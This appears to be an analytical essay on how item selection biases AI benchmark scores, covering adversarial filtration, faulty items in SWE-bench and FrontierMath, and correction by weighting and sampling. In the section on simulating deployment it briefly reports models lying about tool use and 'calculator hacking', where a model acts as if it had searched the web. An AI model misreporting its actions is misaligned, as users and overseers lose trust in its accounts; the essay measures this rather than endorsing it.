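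With an 80% standard, small differences in reliability also produce large differences in the time horizon. METR's usual curve, drawn through 50% success at 16 hours (METR's lower bound for Mythos Preview) and 80% at three hours, gives about 98% success on ten-minute tasks. If 12% of real requests failed regardless of length, because the request was ambiguous, a tool broke or the researcher stepped in, success on ten-minute tasks would fall to 86%, the rate in OpenAI's records. The task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time would fall from three hours to one.

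In his November essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam adjusts newer OpenAI data for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools, and still gets a horizon of only 16 minutes. He puts Google's at about nine minutes. He grants that an expert may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, but argues that the gap is much larger, at 33 times for OpenAI. That ratio, however, uses a benchmark horizon extrapolated from a general index of AI ability. With the horizon METR actually measured, the ratio is between 11 and 15, depending on which of Naam's two essays is used for METR's figure.

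Naam attributes part of the gap to a preference for benchmark tasks that a machine can grade. He may be right, but OpenAI's records are filtered in a similar way, since they include only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish. Researchers also choose what to delegate. High-level planning makes up a tiny share of what the agents write, so the records are little evidence of how well agents would do it. If researchers keep the work that agents would fail at, even these records overstate agents' success on AI research as a whole.

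Agents with a short horizon can still contribute a lot. An agent that needs one correction in a six-hour job counts as a failure by Naam's rule but may save most of a day. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the company's recent acceleration, according to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* Outsiders cannot check this estimate because Anthropic has not published the data.

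OpenAI's later figures are higher. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between March and October 2026, unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. The choice of tasks can therefore greatly affect the success rate even within one company, although some of that range may reflect differences in task length.

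It can also distort the trend. If an agent's work were half monitoring and half serving software, those rates would average 52%. If monitoring grew to three-quarters of the work, the average would rise to about 66% without any improvement in the agent. Monitoring was among the uses that grew most between January and August. OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Giving the March and October agents the same sample of researchers' requests would show how much of the rise came from better agents.

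## Audits of tests made of items that models fail

In METR's second trial, developers held back the jobs on which AI would have saved them the most time, which made AI look less useful than it was. Some benchmark builders select against models on purpose by trying each candidate item on existing models and keeping it only if they get it wrong, a method called *adversarial filtration*. Experts similarly revised tasks for APEX-Agents until agents struggled. Items that models do better on are less likely to be included, so the covariance between inclusion and accuracy is negative and the score understates accuracy on the original candidates.

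### Photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built an image collection called ImageNet-A from photographs that a classifier had mislabelled. They chose 200 ImageNet classes distinct enough that any mistake would be glaring, such as calling a Persian cat a candle. They downloaded photographs of these classes from Flickr, DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. Two versions of the classifier ResNet-50 then labelled ten crops of every photograph. The team deleted a photograph if either version got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. To keep the errors varied, they allowed each confusion at most 15 times. Finally, they selected by hand clear pictures that each showed only one class.

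For dragonflies, the team started with 81,413 photographs. Keeping only those the classifiers got wrong left 8,925, and limiting how often the same confusion could recur reduced these to 1,452. The team chose 80 of those. The whole collection has 7,500 images.

Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of ImageNet's own pictures of ImageNet-A's classes right, but a newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17% of ImageNet-A right. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students got about 90% of it right. Many of the classifiers' errors came from backgrounds. For example, they mistook leafy branches for a capuchin monkey and snow for a shovel.

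ResNet-50's accuracy of 2.17% shows that it has serious blind spots, but doesn't measure how often it fails on unfiltered photographs. The filter removed 89% of the dragonfly photographs before anyone chose the final 80. A classifier that got all the removed photographs and 2% of the others right would score about 89% on the original pool. ResNet-50's true accuracy on that pool is probably lower, because one correctly classified crop out of ten was enough to remove a photograph.

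Later classifiers improved quickly on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Among more accurate models, each extra point of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A.

Simple arithmetic produces much the same pattern. Suppose that stronger classifiers get everything right that weaker ones do, and that the classifier used as the filter is right on 90% of a pool. The filtered test then consists of the other 10%. Weaker classifiers all score zero, and a stronger one with accuracy $a$ on the pool scores

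$$\frac{a-0.9}{0.1}$$

so every extra point on the pool is worth ten on the test. Real classifiers do not share errors this neatly, and ImageNet-A's photographs came from a different pool than ImageNet's. But the calculation shows how the filter can make a modest improvement look dramatic.

The language test SWAG, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a described scene, was also built with adversarial filtration. When it was published, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, Google's language model BERT scored 86%. Taori and colleagues conclude that such filters can create tests that are hard only for the kinds of model that existed at the time.

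### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to academic questions. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, wrote questions with short, checkable answers, with a $500,000 prize pool for the best ones. Before human review, the organisers tested each question on several leading language models. They rejected it if the models answered correctly or, for a multiple-choice question, did better on average than random guessing. Of more than 70,000 logged attempts to submit a question, about 13,000 passed this test. After two rounds of expert review, the public exam had 2,500 questions.

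GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam and o1 scored 8.0%. The smaller model o3-mini, which cannot read images, scored 13.4% on the text-only questions. Phan and colleagues call the low scores "partially by design". Models scored above zero partly because their answers vary, so a model that failed a question during filtering may get it right on a second try. The researchers therefore warn against reading small changes near zero as progress.

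Scores have since risen a great deal. *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning, reports about 25.4% for Grok 4, a 2025 model. In September 2026, Wikipedia's article on the exam listed a best text-only score of 61.4%, a second-hand figure.

Some of a newer model's gain can come from the filter, because filtering lowers the scores of the models used in it more than those of other models. Suppose that models A and B each answer 600 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, including 480 that both get right. If the builders keep only the 400 questions that A failed, A scores zero and B scores 120 out of 400, or 30%. If B is A's successor, it appears to have improved by 30 points, although the two models did equally well on the full set. A would score a few points on a second run if its answers vary between runs.

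The size of this effect depends on how many errors the models share. If B failed every question that A failed, it would score zero too. DenseNet-121, an image classifier that was not used to filter ImageNet-A, scored only about 2%, so it must share most of ResNet-50's errors. Language models may share fewer. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a test of physical common sense on which GPT-1 did not reliably make the same errors as BERT, even though GPT-1 was the weaker model.

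The timing suggests that o3-mini came out too late to be used in filtering the exam's questions, which may account for some of its lead over older models. Running old and new models on a random sample of the rejected questions would show how much of the later rise in scores comes from the filter.

### How faulty items pile up

Selecting questions that models fail also selects questions with mistakes in them. If the official answer to a question is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, and the question is selected for the test.

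The same happens when someone looks through a model's failures on a finished test. Let $f$ be the share of items that are faulty and $a$ the model's accuracy on the sound ones, and suppose the model fails every faulty item. Then

$$\text{share of failures that are faulty} = \frac{f}{f+(1-f)(1-a)}$$

If a test of 1,000 items has 50 faulty ones and a model fails all 50, the faulty share of its failures depends on how many of the 950 sound items it solves. The share is less than 10% for a model that solves half of them, 34% (50 of 145 failures) for one that solves 90%, and 72% (50 of 69) for one that solves 98%. An unchanged test may therefore seem to get worse as models improve.

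Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts for Humanity's Last Exam involved a question with a wrong official answer, and that the models never gave that wrong answer. The reviewers would then have had to catch about 3,500 faulty questions, or 27% of the 13,000 that reached them.

The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam seem to have missed many wrong answers. Phan and colleagues cite an outside audit from July 2025 by FutureHouse, an organisation that develops AI for science. According to the audit's title, about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. That figure is weak evidence about the rest of the exam. According to *ReThinker*, mathematics makes up 45% of the text-only questions, and biology and medicine about 10%.

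### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. All of these tasks had passed the benchmark's screening. At least six programmers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported.

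They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. In 49 of these, the tests require details that the description doesn't mention. One task is to change Pylint, a program that checks Python code, and any fix that doesn't define a function called "get_annotation" fails the tests. SWE-bench's original filter should have removed tasks like this one. In another 26, the tests check for extra features. For one of these, the developers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three although the task describes only one.

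The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because o3 failed them. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI did not audit the other 362, but o3 solved those consistently, so their tests probably accept a correct fix, unless o3 remembered the official one. Some of the 362 may have tests that accept wrong fixes, which an audit of failures is unlikely to find. The 16% is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share of tasks whose tests are too strict, but not of the share with any fault.

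The audit found no serious fault in the other 56 tasks. If a stronger model solved half of them and failed all 82 faulty ones, faulty tasks would make up 75% of its failures.

If no model could pass the faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, worth about 6 points. The model's written reasoning for one of them included the fact that Django 4.1 had introduced the parameter the tests require, which OpenAI takes as a sign of contamination. On this benchmark, then, unfair tests lower scores and memorization raises them, and the total score doesn't show the size of either effect.

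OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified and also sells models that failed these tasks, so it benefits if people blame the tests. Its published examples are easy to check, but they are only a few of the 82. The results on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page leave out 16 of the 500 tasks because Epoch AI has validated only the other 484 on its own computers. That validation is different from judging whether the tests are fair.

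### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. In July 2026, it withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic check of the instructions, tests and models' attempts flagged 286 tasks as suspect, and OpenAI had these reviewed in two ways. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

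These percentages are shares of the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4%. They could be too low, because neither group examined the 445 tasks that the automatic check had passed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reviewed every task and repaired or discarded about two-thirds of them, though a task may need a repair without being broken.

Some faults can raise scores, because the tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the fault the engineers most often named as the main one. The researchers working with agents put the figure at 4.1%.

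The top scores suggest that models passed many of the broken tasks. According to OpenAI, the best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At 80.3%, a model passes about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. With the lower count of 200, it must have passed at least 56. Even if it passed every task whose tests check too little, it must also have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks with other faults, such as overly strict tests or misleading instructions. It may have memorized the official fixes or guessed what the tests required, or the reviewers may have been too quick to call a task broken. So 70% isn't necessarily the highest score a model could reach without cheating.

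### Errors in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, most of them unpublished, that specialists wrote for Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. After a second review of a random subsample, Epoch AI at first estimated that about one problem in 20 had errors. In May 2026, it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI released a new version in June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

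The 42% rate covers the whole set and the first estimate came from a random subsample, so selection cannot explain why the first estimate was so much lower. More likely, the first reviewers missed errors, because checking the answer to a problem that takes days to solve is almost as hard as solving it. The later count may also include smaller errors, but the fatal errors flagged in May were already several times the original estimate.

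The correction raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements. This is mostly because a wrong official answer lowers every strong model's score by about the same amount. Using AI to find the errors could introduce a smaller bias, because a model is less likely to flag a wrong official answer if it makes the same error. Human review of the flagged problems would not find the errors that the AI missed. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so its models' scores need extra caution.

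### Whether hard tests make people underrate models

Bowman (2022), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that understating the abilities of language technology damages researchers' credibility and makes it harder to prepare for the technology's effects. Tests made of items that models fail make such understatement easy. Humanity's Last Exam excludes questions that models could answer when it was built, so o1's score of 8% is not the share of academic questions it could answer. Leading models of the time scored over 90% on MMLU, an older exam that also covers many subjects.

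The argument for using items that models fail is that easy tests cannot separate strong models, which is the reason Phan and colleagues give for writing a new exam. Suppose two models both solve the same 95% of ordinary questions, and one solves 40% of the remaining questions while the other solves 60%. Their overall accuracies are 97% and 98%. On 1,000 randomly chosen questions, the expected one-point difference is about as large as its margin of error. On 1,000 of the hard questions, the expected difference is 20 points, far more than chance would produce.

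Both arguments are sound, but a filtered test gives a reliable ranking only if none of the models being compared was used to filter the items.

In *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)*, Borji (2023) proposes mixing easy and hard items in a test. He argues that tests made only of failures measure the worst case, and that a model that can solve a very hard test won't necessarily solve an easy one. D2O has 8,060 images in 36 categories, some from the web and some from image generators. He kept the images that classifiers got right. The best of the ten classifiers in his main comparison scored about 60% on D2O and about 40% on ImageNet-A. The ten averaged about 30% on D2O and 5% on ImageNet-A. The comparison is rough because it used 29 categories from D2O and only 11 from ImageNet-A.

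Borji says that D2O predicts average performance, but he doesn't define the population he is averaging over. He searched for phrases such as "odd helmet", included drawings and clip art, and favoured strange examples. As with ObjectNet's random poses, the score depends on how common the hard images are in the test, so it may be far from a classifier's accuracy in any particular use.

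## Sampling and weighting methods that correct the bias

When a test such as Borji's mixes easy and hard items in the wrong proportions, a user who knows the right proportions can correct the score by weighting the items to match them.

### Weighting by the chance of inclusion

In *inverse-probability weighting*, each item counts in proportion to one divided by its chance of getting into the benchmark. If one vague request in ten gets in, each vague task stands for ten requests. With $y_i$ equal to 1 if the model gets item $i$ right and 0 if it doesn't, and $\pi_i$ the item's chance of inclusion, the corrected score is

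$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_i y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i}$$

where both sums run over the items in the benchmark. Dividing by $\pi_i$ cancels the over-representation that caused the bias. Here is the calculation for 1,000 requests to the invented agent that scores 0.76 on its benchmark but succeeds with only 0.54 of real requests.

| Kind of request | Real requests | Tasks in the benchmark | Tasks solved | Weight per task | Weighted tasks | Weighted successes |
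|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and testable | 500 | 300 | 240 | 1.67 | 500 | 400 |
| Vague | 300 | 30 | 12 | 10 | 300 | 120 |
| Dependent on others | 200 | 0 | none | none | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 330 | 252 | | 800 | 520 |

The weighted score is 520/800, or 0.65, which is the agent's true success rate on clear and vague requests together. But the benchmark includes none of the other 200 requests, so the overall success rate could be anywhere from 0.52, if the agent fails them all, to 0.72, if it succeeds at them all. Adding more clear and vague tasks would not narrow this range, because its width is the share of requests that had no chance of inclusion. Estimating the overall rate requires every kind of request to have some chance of inclusion, a condition statisticians call *positivity*.

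Weighting can still rank the wrong model first when positivity fails. Agent B trails this agent by eight points on the benchmark but does better on requests that depend on other people. Weighting cuts the gap to 2.5 points, but B's true score is four points higher than this agent's.

Grading a small sample by hand can narrow the range a great deal. Suppose experts check 50 randomly chosen requests that depend on other people and find that the agent succeeds on five. The 95% interval for that group is about 4% to 21%, which puts the overall rate between about 0.53 and 0.56, ignoring chance error in the other two groups.

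Weighting also makes a score less precise. The 30 vague tasks now account for more than a third of the result, so the 95% margin of error grows from about 5 points to 7 or 8. The correction also depends on using the right chances of inclusion. If routine clear requests are twice as likely to be included as fiddly ones, but the user gives all clear tasks the same weight, the corrected score is 0.67 instead of 0.65.

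Few benchmarks have known inclusion probabilities. ObjectNet is an exception for rooms and poses, because it assigned them at random. SWE-bench used fixed rules that excluded every pull request without tests, so weighting the remaining tasks cannot make up for the missing ones.

### Sampling from real requests

Builders can avoid most of this correction by drawing test items at random from a log of what users asked. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI does this to predict how often a new model will misbehave. OpenAI randomly samples ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. The study used about 1.3 million conversations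 from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

Random sampling predicted changes in the rate of misbehaviour much better than real prompts that OpenAI had selected for difficulty. The company's system cards report results on user prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the random sample predicted the direction of the change 12 times, while the difficult prompts did so seven times, which is about chance. OpenAI notes that many of its traditional evaluations also use production traffic. Using real requests therefore doesn't remove the bias if evaluators select them by how models performed.

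For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did not beat a forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but this comparison favours it because a forecast of no change must be wrong in those categories.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues looked for the cause by giving GPT-5.4 conversations from its predecessor's time and from its own, then comparing its replies. Changes in what people asked explained little of the largest errors, which came mostly from differences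 between the test setup and the live system. Without those differences, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

Even a random sample of a log leaves out whatever the log excludes. The ChatGPT study used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It omitted temporary chats, business accounts, API requests, coding-agent sessions and, for technical reasons, any conversation with an attached file. These rules protect privacy but remove much of the professional work that people want benchmarks to represent.

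Logs are harder to use for measuring whether an agent succeeds. A grader can often tell from a reply that a model has misbehaved, but most real requests have no reference answer, and the agent needs the files and tools that the user had. Williams and colleagues worked on the tool problem with about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI staff. They had a language model imitate the tools' responses, using a copy of the code and records of earlier tool use. When a GPT-5.4 judge had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. But the team sampled only from sessions for which it had a complete copy of the code, a filter much like SWE-bench's rule that the software must install and run.

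Researchers outside the company cannot draw such a sample, because the conversations are private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat, a dataset of a million conversations collected in 2023 and 2024 from people who got free use of ChatGPT models in return for letting their transcripts be published. Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of about three on average. The errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of agent-related misbehaviour as for the rest. About two-thirds of the conversations Sheahan and Carroll sampled had at most two messages from the user. People who know that strangers will read their conversations may also avoid sensitive subjects, which would leave those requests underrepresented.

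Users also tend to ask only for what they think will work, so a log from an old model may contain few of the harder requests they would try on a better one. Suppose a new model succeeds with 95% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones. If 10% of the logged requests are hard, it scores 90.5% on them overall. If users then learn what it can do and hard requests rise to 40% of the total, its success rate in use will be 77%. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that past traffic may not match what people ask of a more capable model.

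A log of recent requests is probably close to the right population for predicting how a model will do in its first weeks. It is the wrong population for estimating how much of a company's work an agent could do, because it leaves out work that nobody thought of delegating. A better sample for that estimate would come from asking employees at random times what they are doing, then giving the agent those tasks whether or not anyone would have delegated them.

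Uniform sampling is also inefficient for rare failures, since one that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a test of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely, then correcting for the resulting bias. Suppose a developer has 10 million conversations, marks 100,000 as risky, and tests all of those plus a random 1% of the rest. The model fails in 40 of the risky conversations and one of the others. The uncorrected rate is about 2,060 failures per 10 million, but giving the failure outside the risky group a weight of 100 reduces the estimate to 140. Weighting corrects the bias, but the estimate is still very imprecise because most of it depends on one conversation.

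The same approach would work for tests made of items that models fail. If builders kept a random tenth of the items that models got right and gave each a weight of ten, users could estimate accuracy on the whole pool of candidate items. Humanity's Last Exam rejected all the questions that models got right, so users cannot make that estimate from its published items alone.

### Sampling from a list of work

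O*NET's list of occupations and their duties includes work that nobody yet gives to an agent. Wang and colleagues mapped agent benchmarks to this list and propose three principles for benchmarks of work. First, builders should cover more fields and skills, especially neglected digital work such as management and law. Second, they should make tasks realistic and complex, either by having people write them or by generating them from realistic combinations of duties. Third, they should evaluate agents at intermediate steps as well as at the end, using recordings of people doing the work to find those steps.

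The team measures coverage as the share of the list's categories that a benchmark's tasks include. GDPval's 220 public tasks cover 47.8% of the categories, while WorkArena, a benchmark of office work with 16,833 tasks, covers 26.1%, based on a sample of 300. All 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5%. These percentages match whole numbers of O*NET's 23 broad job families (47.8% is 11 of 23), so one legal task appears to be enough to count legal work as covered. High coverage therefore helps with positivity, since fewer categories are missing altogether, but it doesn't put the categories in the right proportions. It also doesn't ensure variety within a category, since a benchmark could cover every job family with only short, clearly worded tasks.

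A benchmark that starts from a complete list of tasks can still lose most of them to filtering. *Self-building benchmarks* (del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, 2025) started with all 2,058 core duties that O*NET lists for 123 occupations in business and finance, computing and mathematics, and management. The plan was for a language model to write and mark a practical exam for each duty, using only text and no tools. Only 149 duties, or 7%, were suitable. The leading models had median scores of 65% to 79% on these exams. If a model could do 75% of the testable duties, its success rate on the full list could be anywhere from 5% to 98%.

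The quality check used by del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler may favour the models further. The same language model wrote each exam, its answer key and the program that marked it, and the researchers discarded the exam if the key could not get full marks after several attempts. This check removes broken exams, but probably also duties that language models find hard to work through. Still, because the researchers started from a list, anyone can see how much is missing, which is not possible with a benchmark built from whatever tasks its makers could find.

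### Small subsets of a benchmark

Running an agent on hundreds of tasks is expensive, so some researchers look for a small subset that is representative of the full benchmark. Such a subset also has any bias that the benchmark has.

Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, chose subsets of four benchmarks for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. One is OSWorld, which tests work in ordinary desktop programs. The team described each of 295 OSWorld tasks by how nine models had done on it, so that two tasks are close together if the same models succeed and fail on both. They then searched for the subset $S$ of the benchmark $B$ with the smallest *energy distance*,

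$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{2\,\bar{d}_{SB} - \bar{d}_{SS} - \bar{d}_{BB}}{\bar{d}}$$

$\bar{d}_{SB}$ is the average distance between a task in the subset and a task in the benchmark, $\bar{d}_{SS}$ and $\bar{d}_{BB}$ are the average distances within each, and $\bar{d}$ is the average distance between two different tasks. The value is zero when the subset has the same spread of results as the whole benchmark. The formula does not take into account what people do with computers.

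To test the method, they left out one model at a time, chose a subset from the other models' results, and used it to predict the missing model's full score. With 50 tasks, the predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.983 with the real one, and the average error was 2.16 points, compared with 4.02 for random subsets with a spread of difficulties. But part of that improvement looks like luck, because the method's error was 4.36 points with 49 tasks and 4.21 with 51. The predicted ranking was stable at all three sizes, so the evidence that the subset preserves OSWorld's ranking is stronger than the evidence that it predicts scores to within two points.

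*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) also found, across eight agent benchmarks, that removing tasks preserves agents' rankings better than their scores. The study kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed, because tasks that nearly all agents pass or fail do little to distinguish between them. On seven of the benchmarks, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, and the resulting rankings had correlations of about 0.9 or higher with the full-benchmark rankings. The eighth, SciCode, had too few tasks of medium difficulty. Keeping only the hardest tasks was by far the worst method tested, with an average correlation of 0.64.

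Ndzomga calls benchmark tasks a "convenience sample" and says that running more of them cannot remove the bias. He argues that rankings are more trustworthy than scores because stretching or shifting the whole scale leaves the order unchanged. That holds when the bias affects every agent in the same way. But leaving out requests that depend on other people hurts agent B more than its rival, and a subset that preserves the benchmark's ranking also preserves that error.

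### What benchmark builders can publish

Users can correct a benchmark score only if they know how the builders chose the items. The most useful things to publish are a description of the candidate pool, the number of candidates that each filter removed, and separate scores for easy and hard items. Separate scores let users reweight the results to match their own work, which may be easier or harder than the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, averaged about 52% on FrontierCode. If 80% of a developer's tasks matched the easiest third of the benchmark in difficulty, 15% the middle third and 5% the hardest, the developer could expect an average of nearly 80%, provided the tasks in each third resembled the developer's own.

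Publishing results for every task would allow many more such corrections. Ndzomga asks benchmark operators to publish a single file with a row for each agent and task, giving the outcome, the model, the agent program and the date. This takes almost no work, since operators already have the data. Adding each task's field, the estimated time a human would need and the task's chance of inclusion would let users apply their own weights.

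*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) notes that most benchmarks of work still describe only their tasks, environments and metrics. It derives four more design choices that builders should state, three from research on how people organise knowledge work and one from validity theory, which concerns the conclusions that a test score can support. Stating these choices makes a benchmark's limits easier to see, but it doesn't provide the numbers needed to correct a score.

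Counts of rejected items are more useful when they come with results on those items. Aggarwal and colleagues report that three reviewers independently judged which of OSWorld's original 369 tasks depend on live websites. The reviewers agreed to keep 295 and drop 67, and the team also dropped the seven on which they disagreed. This filter is reasonable because a website can change between two tests. But people use live websites all the time, and an agent that succeeds on 90% of the remaining tasks could succeed on anywhere from 72% to 92% of the original set. Running it on even 20 or 30 of the dropped tasks would narrow that range.

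The filter also complicates comparisons with people. On the 50-task subset, GPT-6 Astra scored about 91% at its low reasoning setting, and Aggarwal and colleagues plot agents' scores beside a human success rate of 72.4%, which comes from all 369 original tasks. Depending on how people did on the 74 dropped tasks, their success rate on the other 295 could be anywhere from 65% to 91%. Human results for each task would make it possible to calculate the exact rate.
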